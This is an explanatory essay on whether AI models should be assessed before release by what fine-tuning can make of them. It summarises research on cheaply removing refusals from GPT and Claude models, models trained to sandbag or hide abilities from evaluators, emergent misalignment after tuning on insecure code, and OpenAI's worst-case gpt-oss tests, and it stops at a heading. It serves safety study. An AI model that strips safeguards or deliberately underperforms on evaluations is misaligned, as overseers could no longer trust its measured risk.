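# Should AI models be judged before deployment by what fine-tuning can make of them?

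## What does it mean to count fine-tuning in a model's risk?

Fine-tuning means training a finished AI model further on a smaller dataset or set of tasks. Businesses use it to fit a general model to their own documents, style or trade. It can also undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. This complicates safety testing before release, because the model somebody ends up using may behave quite differently from the one the developer tested.

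In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) trained a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 through the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to its customers. The original model declined to write a phishing email to steal people's passwords, but the copy wrote it. Suppose OpenAI were preparing its safety assessment just before GPT-4.1's launch. Should the assessment describe the model that declines or the copy that complies? The choice might not matter much for a phishing email, which does modest harm. If the request were for help with a biological weapon, it could decide whether the model should be released at all.

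### Weights, and how further training changes them

A language model is a network of simple computing units. Each connection between units has a strength, a number called a weight, and the weights together determine what the model does with an input. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers first pre-train the model on vast amounts of text and images, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A lighter round of post-training then makes the model useful and, among other things, teaches it to refuse some requests. The refusals aren't held in a separate part of the network that could be locked, so anyone who can keep training the model can change them along with everything else.

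In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies inputs paired with the answers they should get, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights until its answers resemble the supplied ones. The gains can be large. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) mentions a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that was tuned on expert demonstrations and reached a state-of-the-art score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. Reinforcement fine-tuning uses grades instead of supplied answers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, which covers a service the company is now winding down, explains that a program grades each answer the model produces and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

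Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces how many numbers fine-tuning has to learn, and it works with either kind of feedback. It leaves a table of original weights W unchanged and learns a correction, the product of two thin tables U and V, so the tuned model uses W + UV. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If U has eight columns and V has eight rows, training has to learn only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. The correction, called an adapter, fits in a small file that people can store and share separately from the model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a set of programs for stripping a model's safeguards to measure how dangerous it is without them, includes LoRA so that testers can handle large models.

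The kind of feedback matters for risk. An attacker needs good answers to build a supervised dataset on a dangerous subject, but a grader only has to recognise success, which is usually obvious in computer security. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to study a hypothetical attacker with an open coding model, eight hours on one high-end chip and no outside help. The attacker could raise the model's score on a set of hacking puzzles by more than 40% relative to the starting point. One of the five methods tested was to train the model on its own successful attempts. The other four (more attempts, more steps per attempt, better prompts and a better workflow) left the weights unchanged, so the improvement cannot be attributed to fine-tuning alone.

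### Who holds the weights

A customer of hosted fine-tuning has no access to the model's weights. The customer uploads data, the developer trains and keeps a copy of the model, and the customer sends requests to that copy over the internet. The developer can therefore intervene at several points. It can screen the data, and providers do run classifiers that reject datasets with too much harmful material. It can also test the tuned copy before making it available, monitor the customer's requests, and shut the copy down.

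Being able to inspect a fine-tuning job doesn't guarantee catching an attack. Egler and colleagues built an automated auditor that could read the training data and question the model from both before and after fine-tuning. They tested it on eight attacks whose data had already passed ordinary content screening. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless jobs, the auditor caught 56.2% of the malicious ones.

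With an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, the developer loses all of these chances. A developer can restrict or withdraw a closed model and see who uses it for what, but nobody can recall a published file, according to *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 pilot study of terrorist misuse by the Combating Terrorism Center (CTC) at West Point, the US military academy. Bengio and colleagues note that websites hosting models can take a copy down, but a determined person will find another, and the developer cannot make anyone install a corrected version. Filters outside the weights don't help, since the person running the model can leave them out. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written by the Beijing safety group Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) also point out that ordinary users need no skill in modifying models.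 One competent team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for everybody else.

Fine-tuning is a risk for closed models as well as for those with open weights. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that ten training examples and less than $0.20 were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, comply with most harmful requests. It concludes that a closed model that users can fine-tune is much closer in risk to an open one than the label suggests. Providers have since tightened their screening, but in *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), Murphy, Bowen and colleagues still removed the safeguards from OpenAI models and from an Anthropic model on Amazon's platform, both behind moderation systems. A developer that hosts the model can still shut down a harmful fine-tuned copy once somebody notices it, which is not possible when the copy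 is on a stranger's hard drive.

### What a model can do, what it tends to do, and what harm follows

A refusal is better evidence of a model's tendencies than of its abilities. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) says a model has a capability if it would usually succeed at a task if it tried, and defines its propensities as its behavioral tendencies. A model may know how to teach somebody to make a bioweapon but refrain from doing so. Developers use the same terms. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta's assessment of a coding model, separates the tasks the model can complete from the behaviors it may exhibit along the way. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, an assessor needs to know both, because capability determines what harm is possible and propensity affects how likely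 it is.

Fine-tuning can change a model's propensities or its capabilities. Stanford HAI's researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, none of them about bombs, and the model would then explain how to make one. They took this to mean that the tuning had exposed something already in the model, which would make it a change of propensity. The improved score on SWE-bench looks like a change of capability, since nobody supposes that the untuned model could already make the extra software repairs but refused to. The two changes call for different tests, and much of the disagreement about pre-release assessment is about whether both should count.

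Testers use capability elicitation to find out what a model can do, drawing out its best performance through prompting, tools, extra computation or training. They commonly start with a helpful-only version, which follows instructions without refusing. Without one, a tester who asks a biology question may mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge. Results also depend heavily on how hard the testers try. In an example from Egler and colleagues, one tuned copy of GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers to 4% of a standard set of questions, and to 57% once the auditor phrased them in the way the copy had been trained to respond to. Effort affects measured ability too. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites work in which tuning on a few examples, together with longer reasoning, took a model well past its advertised scores. A test result is therefore a lower bound,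 and the true figure may be some way above it.

Developers use these results to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated such a policy in 2025, by Bengio and colleagues' count. The policies usually take an if-then form, but whether a model meets the "if" condition has no definite answer until somebody specifies which version of the model to test.

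A model's capability is also only one part of its risk. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and a capable model causes harm only when someone who wants to misuse it gets access and the safeguards fail. Tse and colleagues consider four factors: the environment in which people run the model, the actors who might cause harm, the enabling capability, and society's resilience. On their account, the same capability can be tolerable behind a developer's interface but intolerable in a model that people can download, because the other factors have changed.

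### The question, stated exactly

Let M be the model as the developer means to release it, with its refusals and safeguards in place, and let R(M) be the risk it poses in that form. Let B be a fine-tuning budget, meaning the data, computation, money, skill and time that an attacker can put into modifying it. Then define

R(M, B) = the highest value of R(M′) among all versions M′ that someone can reach from M within budget B.

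With a fine-tuning budget of zero, the only reachable version of model M is M itself, so R(M, 0) = R(M). Every version reachable with a smaller budget is also reachable with a larger one, so R(M, B) never falls as B grows. The risk also depends on how people access the model. A hosting service can shrink the set of reachable versions by blocking certain datasets, and it can lower the risk of the remaining versions by monitoring its customers.

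We can't use "the worst that anyone could make of this model" as a standard until we fix the attacker's budget, B. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. An attacker with that much money could train a new frontier model over the weights of even a feeble one. R(M, B) would then be enormous for every model, and we would learn nothing about M from it. One remedy is to keep B small. Another is to consider marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with other models and tools, by comparing R(M, B) with the risk from spending the same budget on those alternatives.

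Researchers already treat risk as a function of the computation available to the attacker when the attack consists of prompts. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) plots the share of attacks that succeed against the average computation used on them, and uses the plot to find how much computation an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. If the attack never reaches that rate within the computation limit, the figure is infinite. The same kind of analysis applies to fine-tuning, but its "risk" is only a success rate, so a model that complies immediately but contains no dangerous knowledge would score as highly risky.

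Suppose a developer should not release a model whose risk exceeds some level T. If R(M) already exceeds T, the model should not be released, regardless of fine-tuning. If R(M, B) stays below T for every budget worth worrying about, it can be. For example, OpenAI reported that adversarially fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight models, did not reach the company's high capability thresholds. Counting fine-tuning changes the decision only when T lies between R(M) and R(M, B), so that the model is acceptable as shipped but unacceptable as someone might fine-tune it. The dispute is about which number should govern the decision in that case, for which kinds of release, and at what B.

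At least three answers are possible.

| Position | Hosted, no fine-tuning offered | Hosted, fine-tuning offered | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count fine-tuning always | R(M, B) | R(M, B) | R(M, B) |
| Count it only where the developer permits it or releases the weights | R(M) | R(M, B) | R(M, B) |
| Never count it beyond removing refusals | Risk of the helpful-only version | Risk of the helpful-only version | Risk of the helpful-only version |

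Anyone who counts fine-tuning in a model's risk has to explain why it matters for a model that no outsider can fine-tune. The usual reason is that outsiders may be able to later, because a thief could copy the weights, or the developer could publish them or start selling fine-tuning. Bengio and colleagues report no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but they doubt that current security would hold against the most capable attackers.

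If an assessment counts fine-tuning only where the developer allows it, it reflects what outsiders can do to the model. This approach has wide support for open-weight models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* holds that a worst-case assessment of such a model requires analysis of malicious fine-tuning, which aims to remove refusals or raise dangerous capability. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* names gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model known to have had malicious fine-tuning tests reported before release.

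The refusals-only position holds that developers are responsible for what they put into a model, which a helpful-only version shows, while attackers are responsible for whatever they add with fresh data and expertise. Similarly, a university is not responsible for a chemistry graduate's later crimes. Wei and colleagues partly accept this reasoning when they forbid their imaginary attacker any outside knowledge, because it would obscure whether the model had contributed to the risk. But their attacker still made the model better at hacking, using only the model and feedback from the puzzles. The helpful-only test would miss that gain, which seems to be largely the model's contribution.

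Even people who agree that permission is what matters can disagree about the middle column of the table. Tse and colleagues would assess open weights by the most that a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning, and a proprietary model by its behavior as deployed, though they acknowledge that fine-tuning services can override the safeguards of hosted models. Murphy and colleagues instead argue that, until someone invents safeguards that survive further training, companies and policymakers should treat the release of any fine-tunable model, hosted or not, as the simultaneous release of its "evil twin", equally capable and willing to do anything.

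## What does fine-tuning change in a model?

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, bring out an ability that the model has but doesn't show in ordinary use, and add an ability that the model lacked. The "evil twin" that Murphy and colleagues warn about reflects only the first effect, since it differs from the original model only in what it will agree to do. If fine-tuning only removed refusals, a tester could measure the danger of the worst fine-tuned version by testing a helpful-only version. If it also brings out hidden ability, the tester has to train the model on the dangerous task before trusting a low score. If it adds ability, the danger depends partly on what the attacker supplies, so testing the existing model cannot determine it.

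### Removing refusals

A refusal is one of a model's possible answers, so supervised fine-tuning on examples of compliance makes refusing less likely, and the effect extends to requests that weren't among the examples. This takes little data because the weights already contain the knowledge needed to answer. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) undid much of the safety training of Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta, with five updates of the weights. They concluded that safety training changes a model only superficially.

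The researchers tested the models on 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, the attack Stanford HAI describes, raised the share of instructions that drew responses with the highest harmfulness grade from 1.8% to 88.8%. For the Llama model, the share rose from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples and to about 80% with fifty.

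*Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) showed that fine-tuning could remove most refusals even from GPT-4, the most capable model of its day. The researchers used 340 examples, at a total cost they put at under $245. On 59 requests that broke OpenAI's terms of service, the rate of harmful answers rose from 6.8% to 94.9%. The 6.8% represents four requests, one of which was for tax advice, so even that figure overstates how often the original model gave harmful answers. GPT-4 kept nearly all of its ability. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 82.0% to 81.3%, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 37% to 35%. The tuned model still refused some requests, at first turning down six of 16 harder ones.

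Those are old models, but in 2025 the research nonprofit FAR.AI repeated the exercise on the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers fine-tune. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, along with an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They scored answers with StrongREJECT, a benchmark that measures both whether a model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is. The models refused almost everything before fine-tuning and none scored above 6%, but all four scored above 80% afterwards. In a fuller paper, Murphy and colleagues added GPT-4.1 and got close to the maximum score on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Fine-tuning a closed model cost about $50 on average, and making a helpful-only GPT-4.1 took less than an hour.

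It is harder to tell whether the models remained useful. Three of the four OpenAI models that the FAR.AI team checked kept their MMLU scores, but GPT-4.1 mini's score fell. *Illusory Safety* also describes a tuned DeepSeek model that refused only 1.7% of requests and scored over 93% on StrongREJECT, higher than a version that still worked properly, even though it no longer reasoned before answering and gave much worse answers. The benchmark doesn't check whether an answer is correct or complete, so a model could score highly with a fluent recipe that would fail. Prompts designed to bypass refusals also make a model's answers worse, usually more than fine-tuning does, which is one reason an attacker might prefer to fine-tune.

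These experiments give an assessor good reason to ignore refusals when judging a model that outsiders can fine-tune, but they don't show how dangerous any of the models was. As Murphy and colleagues say, once every model will comply, the important question is how capable each one is of causing harm.

### Bringing out ability the model does not show

If a helpful-only version of a model does badly on a biology test, it may have little knowledge of biology, or the tester's prompts may fail to bring out the knowledge it has. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to typical inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to give good answers. A reasonable prompt doesn't supply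 the ability. For example, it can ask the model to translate French as a professional would, but it can't include a French dictionary.

Researchers know of few natural cases of hidden ability, so Greenblatt and colleagues created some. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning the models without the password. They could measure how much of the ability each method missed by comparing the results with how well the models did when given the password.

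Training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks that call for a long answer, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, took a few hundred examples, probably because each answer carries so little information. Demonstrations in one subject often unlocked other subjects too, even when each subject had a different password. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several ways of unlocking such models and likewise found that methods based on fine-tuning generally worked best, ahead of prompting with worked examples.

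Fine-tuning may not bring out a model's full ability if the demonstrations are weak. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model, the locked model did better than the weaker one but often stayed well below its full ability, however many answers they supplied. They point out that this makes Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 less reassuring, because those tests used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. If a model can do a task better than the people testing it, nobody may be able to write demonstrations good enough to bring out that ability.

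Reinforcement fine-tuning, which needs no demonstrations, recovered most of the hidden coding ability. It did much worse on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a very weak model and so rarely produced a correct solution that training could reward.

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran a larger test, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team tried to identify those two. Training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored both models' full performance. Training them to stop refusing, as the helpful-only approach does, did not, and neither did training on demonstrations of tasks on which they weren't holding back. So a helpful-only version of a model can do badly on a dangerous task that it would do well after training on a single example.

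The auditors still misjudged three of the five models, partly because honest models sometimes also improved after a demonstration. This is a serious problem for detecting whether a model is hiding an ability, but it matters much less for estimating misuse risk. If one example is enough to raise a model's score, an attacker can get the higher score whether the model was hiding the ability or learned it quickly.

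Results from models with artificial locks may overstate how easily fine-tuning recovers a hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues installed most of their locks by fine-tuning, and more fine-tuning may easily remove what fine-tuning added. When they trained very small models with the lock in place from the start, unlocking took two to four times as much data, though still not much. Newer test models are harder to unlock. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained models that resisted reinforcement fine-tuning on biosecurity and AI research tasks, although supervised training on examples quickly recovered the ability. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, built a model that partly withstands several kinds of further training. A low score after a brief attempt at fine-tuning is therefore better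 evidence that an ability is absent than a low score from prompting, but it doesn't prove it.

### Adding ability

A single example cannot teach a model to program, so if its coding improves sharply after one, the model must already have had most of the skill. The more data and computation an improvement takes, the more plausible it is that fine-tuning supplied the ability. There's no sharp line between drawing out an existing ability and adding a new one, but it helps to know how much improvement a given amount of data and computation produces.

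*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit for such improvements, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the number of times more computation a model's training would need to reach the same test score without the enhancement. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that researchers had tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, and Toolformer did better than match it, so the gain was more than 20.

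| Enhancement | Does it change the weights? | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning a model to use tools (Toolformer) | Yes | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% |
| Tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | Yes | About 10 | About 2.5% |
| Tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | Yes | About 5 on science and engineering, over 67 on mathematics | About 10% |
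| Putting worked examples in the prompt | No | Over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | None |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | No | Over 9 on many tests | None |

Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above five, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. They cite an estimate of $50 million for the computation that trained GPT-4, 1% of which would be $500,000. Far more people can afford that than can afford to train a frontier model.

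The measure has limits. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and mostly derived lower bounds from other people's results. A gain of 20 on arithmetic doesn't imply a gain of 20 on chemistry. The measure also doesn't distinguish between making a model better at a task and making it more likely to attempt the task. The largest figure in the survey, over 3,900, is for training GPT-3 to follow instructions, which brought no gain on many other language tests. Much of the 3,900 figure presumably came from getting the model to attempt what people asked.

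Even so, the survey makes it hard to defend assessing only the model as shipped. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, in which a developer would apply stronger protections before a model reaches the level of ability considered dangerous. The buffer would have to allow for prompting and tools as well as fine-tuning, since some of the large gains come without changing the weights.

Training for reasoning has since become a major source of improvement. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared early reasoning models with their likely predecessors and estimated a roughly tenfold gain (plausible range 1 to 100). It attributed about half of the gain to the training and half to letting the model think for longer. If the two multiply, each is worth a factor of about three. The estimate depends on guesses about which model came from which, and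 around 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. The gains were largest in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

### Does reinforcement fine-tuning teach or only sharpen?

Reinforcement fine-tuning works only if the model sometimes earns a reward. Researchers disagree about whether the process can give a model new abilities or only make existing ones more reliable.

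Much of the dispute depends on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts. It will almost certainly fail on a single attempt, but it has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of succeeding at least once in 256. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring which problems it can solve at all.

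Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after reinforcement training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems before training than after it, given 128 attempts at each. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the reasoning behind the original model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest problems in a school mathematics set, and found a sound derivation for 24 of them.

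On this view, training concentrates the model's attempts on approaches that already worked, and some rarer approaches disappear. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), for example, reinforcement training raised the single-attempt score of Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, by 2.1 percentage points, but its score with 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that the standard method gets stuck because problems the model never solves yield no successful attempts to learn from, and those are the problems that would extend its range. The paper's remedy is a curriculum, which adds outside structure so that rewards begin to appear.

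Other researchers think a model can learn something new by combining things it can already do. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement training improves the simple steps of a task until the model can complete chains of reasoning that were absent before. Suppose a task has ten steps. If the model gets each step right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, it completes the task about 60% of the time. No single step is new, but someone who had tested the original model with 64 attempts would almost certainly have concluded that it couldn't do the task.

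Experiments support this, under certain conditions. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) studied puzzles in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target, and found that training carried over to longer puzzles and to arrangements of steps the model hadn't seen. According to *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), reinforcement training can combine skills only if the model already has the component skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that having the component skills may not be enough. Its model could do each part of a chained problem, but reinforcement training didn't improve its performance on the chains unless earlier supervised training had included some simple ones.

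*Composition-RL* (2026) reports large gains in larger models. After training on problems joined in pairs, a model with 4 billion weights averaged 69% on problems joined in threes, compared with 40% for the same model trained on single problems. For a model with 30 billion weights, the figures were 78% and 58%. These scores are averages over eight attempts, so they show better reliability on harder problems, but they don't show whether the original model could have solved those problems given hundreds of tries.

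Part of the disagreement seems to be about what counts as new. Yue and colleagues concede that a model choosing words at random would eventually write a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. Saying that a model could already solve a problem therefore means little without a stated limit on attempts. The experiments also mostly test fairly small models on mathematics, code or puzzles, so they cannot show how far a much longer training run on a frontier model would go. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still describes the question as open.

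Even if fine-tuning only sharpens abilities a model already has, it can make the model much more dangerous. An attacker who can test an exploit on a practice copy of a system can fail hundreds of times, and may not need fine-tuning. Someone following laboratory instructions can't fail that often, because each failure uses up weeks of work and materials. In that person's hands, a model that is right half the time is far more dangerous than one that is right 1% of the time, even if both can solve the same problems given enough attempts. The shortage of inexpensive ways to grade attempts at laboratory work limits this attacker.

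It is less disputed that supervised training on a stronger model's answers can add ability. Yue and colleagues found that it extended the range of problems a model could solve, because the stronger model's answers introduced ways of reasoning that the weaker one lacked. An attacker with access to a stronger model can therefore add ability to a weaker one. But it's doubtful how much of the resulting danger should be attributed to the weaker model, since the attacker could have used the stronger one instead.

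### Changes that nobody intended

Customers may weaken a model's safeguards through fine-tuning without meaning to. Qi and colleagues tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of harmful instructions whose answers received the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. With Dolly, it rose from 4.5% to 23.9%. The Llama model also deteriorated, but less. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) reports a more extreme case, in which fine-tuning on harmless datasets raised GPT-4's average harmfulness from 1.07 to 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. Screening the training data offers little protection against this because the data contain nothing objectionable.

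To explain why harmless data can make a model less safe, Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its safety training as it learns other things, or that practice at being helpful may work against refusing. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned a copy of a model on harmful answers and recorded the direction in which its weights moved. When they then trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 ordinary examples from Dolly, its weights drifted steadily in the same direction. Moving a model's weights directly along that direction also made it less safe, which suggests that the drift was a cause of the loss of safety.

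Most of the safety loss came late in training. During the first stage, the weights changed quickly, but the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1 as the weights changed more slowly. A customer who checked the model early in training might reasonably have concluded that little was wrong.

Besides removing refusals, fine-tuning can accidentally make a model behave badly on subjects unrelated to its training examples. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. On subjects that had nothing to do with code, the tuned model said, for instance, that AIs should enslave humans, and gave dangerous advice. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of open-ended questions, while the original model never did. When the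 researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, the effect disappeared. The code was the same, so the effect apparently depended on the kind of assistant the examples portrayed.

Later work supports that reading. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI team found a pattern of internal activity, associated with morally dubious characters, that became stronger in the misaligned models. The team could make the behavior worse by strengthening the pattern directly, or better by weakening it. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its good behavior. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues offer the complementary explanation that behaving badly in general is a simpler and more stable way for a model to fit the training data than behaving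 badly in only one area.

Betley and colleagues also trained a version that misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, a fault that ordinary tests would miss. It's unclear how often honest customers would cause anything similar. A company might well train a model on its own faulty code, but it's unlikely that every example would be faulty.

In one sense, a model's risk profile already includes the versions that well-meaning customers produce by accident, because R(M, B) covers them too. But R(M, B) is a maximum, and customers aren't searching for the worst version. To predict what they will produce, an assessor needs to know how often ordinary fine-tuning makes a model less safe, and how much safety is typically lost.

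If a company does something eccentric with a downloaded model, the developer can fairly object that customers choose their own data and sell their own products. That objection is less convincing when the developer sells the fine-tuning and ordinary data such as Alpaca or Dolly causes the damage, because the developer can test such datasets before launch and act on the results. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 examples of safe behavior into the Alpaca data, the rate of worst-grade answers fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, still about four times the rate before fine-tuning.

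Fine-tuning that accidentally weakens a model's safety training also affects the risk of deliberate misuse. Qi and colleagues imagine a school that tunes a model as a tutor for its pupils and assumes the original safety training will survive. If it doesn't, anyone who can talk to the tutor can use a model with weakened refusals without training anything. A budget that counts only the attacker's own money and skill leaves out this kind of access. So the risk profile of a model that customers can fine-tune should include the typical result of ordinary tuning, reported separately from the worst case.

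## How is a worst-case version built and tested before release?

A developer can estimate the worst case by training its own model toward harm, as an attacker might, and then measuring what the result can do. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it published the weights of gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of such a test. The paper was later presented at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference.

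Before then, developers mostly reported how often an open-weight model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues cite Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples, and object that refusal rates describe only the model as released. The blogger TheZvi wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* that developers had historically ignored malicious fine-tuning.

### Why biology and computer security

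OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a threshold called High. A model reaches High in biology if it could give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. Biology was the most pressing area because OpenAI had just started treating ChatGPT Agent as High in it. OpenAI's models were further from High in cybersecurity, but the company thought fine-tuning could plausibly bring gpt-oss to that threshold.

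The researchers didn't fine-tune for self-improvement, which here means speeding up AI research. They judged gpt-oss to be far from the High threshold and doubted that modest extra training would change that, since its training had already included many software and research tasks. OpenAI did test the released model and a helpful-only version on such tasks, and neither came close to the threshold. So for self-improvement, the assessment relies on a prediction of what fine-tuning would do. That is reasonable for a model well short of the threshold but would be harder to defend for a stronger one.

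### Training the model toward harm

OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further. To simulate the attacker, OpenAI trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has about 117 billion weights, using the reinforcement-learning system behind its own reasoning models.

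The researchers started by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. It soon refused almost no such requests, and its general reasoning scores held up. For the biology version, they then trained the model on specialist questions from public and internal collections and let it search the web. In early experiments, it trailed human experts most at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they added training on that task. They trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve a hidden string of text.

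OpenAI published neither the tuned weights nor the detailed recipe. This keeps them from attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how hard the company searched for a dangerous version.

### The biology results

Wallace and colleagues compared the tuned model with a helpful-only version of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. They also compared it with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The table combines their results with the human baselines in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

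| Test | What it asks for | Expert baseline | Tuned gpt-oss against experts | Tuned gpt-oss against other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Detailed answers on the five stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below o3, level with the three open models |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice answers that usually take hands-on experience | 80% for the experts' most common answer, 63% for a strong individual expert | Between the two | Within about a point of o3, level with Kimi K2 |
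| ProtocolQA | The error in a published laboratory procedure | 54% for the higher baseline, 42% for the median expert | Below both | Below o3, slightly above DeepSeek |
| TroubleshootingBench | The error in a procedure that isn't available online | 36.4% for a strong individual expert | Below | Below o3, above the three open models |

The released version of gpt-oss scored about 0% on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them. After tuning, the model beat the experts on the same test, so anyone who looked only at the first score would have concluded that it posed no danger there.

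Wallace and colleagues reported that the tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss scored 1.2 points lower, and OpenAI's model card also ranks o3 first. Wallace and colleagues used a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, which may explain the discrepancy, but a gap this small could easily be noise.

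SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. SecureBio also tried the model on longer design and screening tasks, and found that it was less reliable than o3 and gave shallower answers.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to web browsing. The biology training itself seems to have added less. The researchers also tried taking the most common answer from several copies of the model, but this didn't raise the scores.

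### The cybersecurity results

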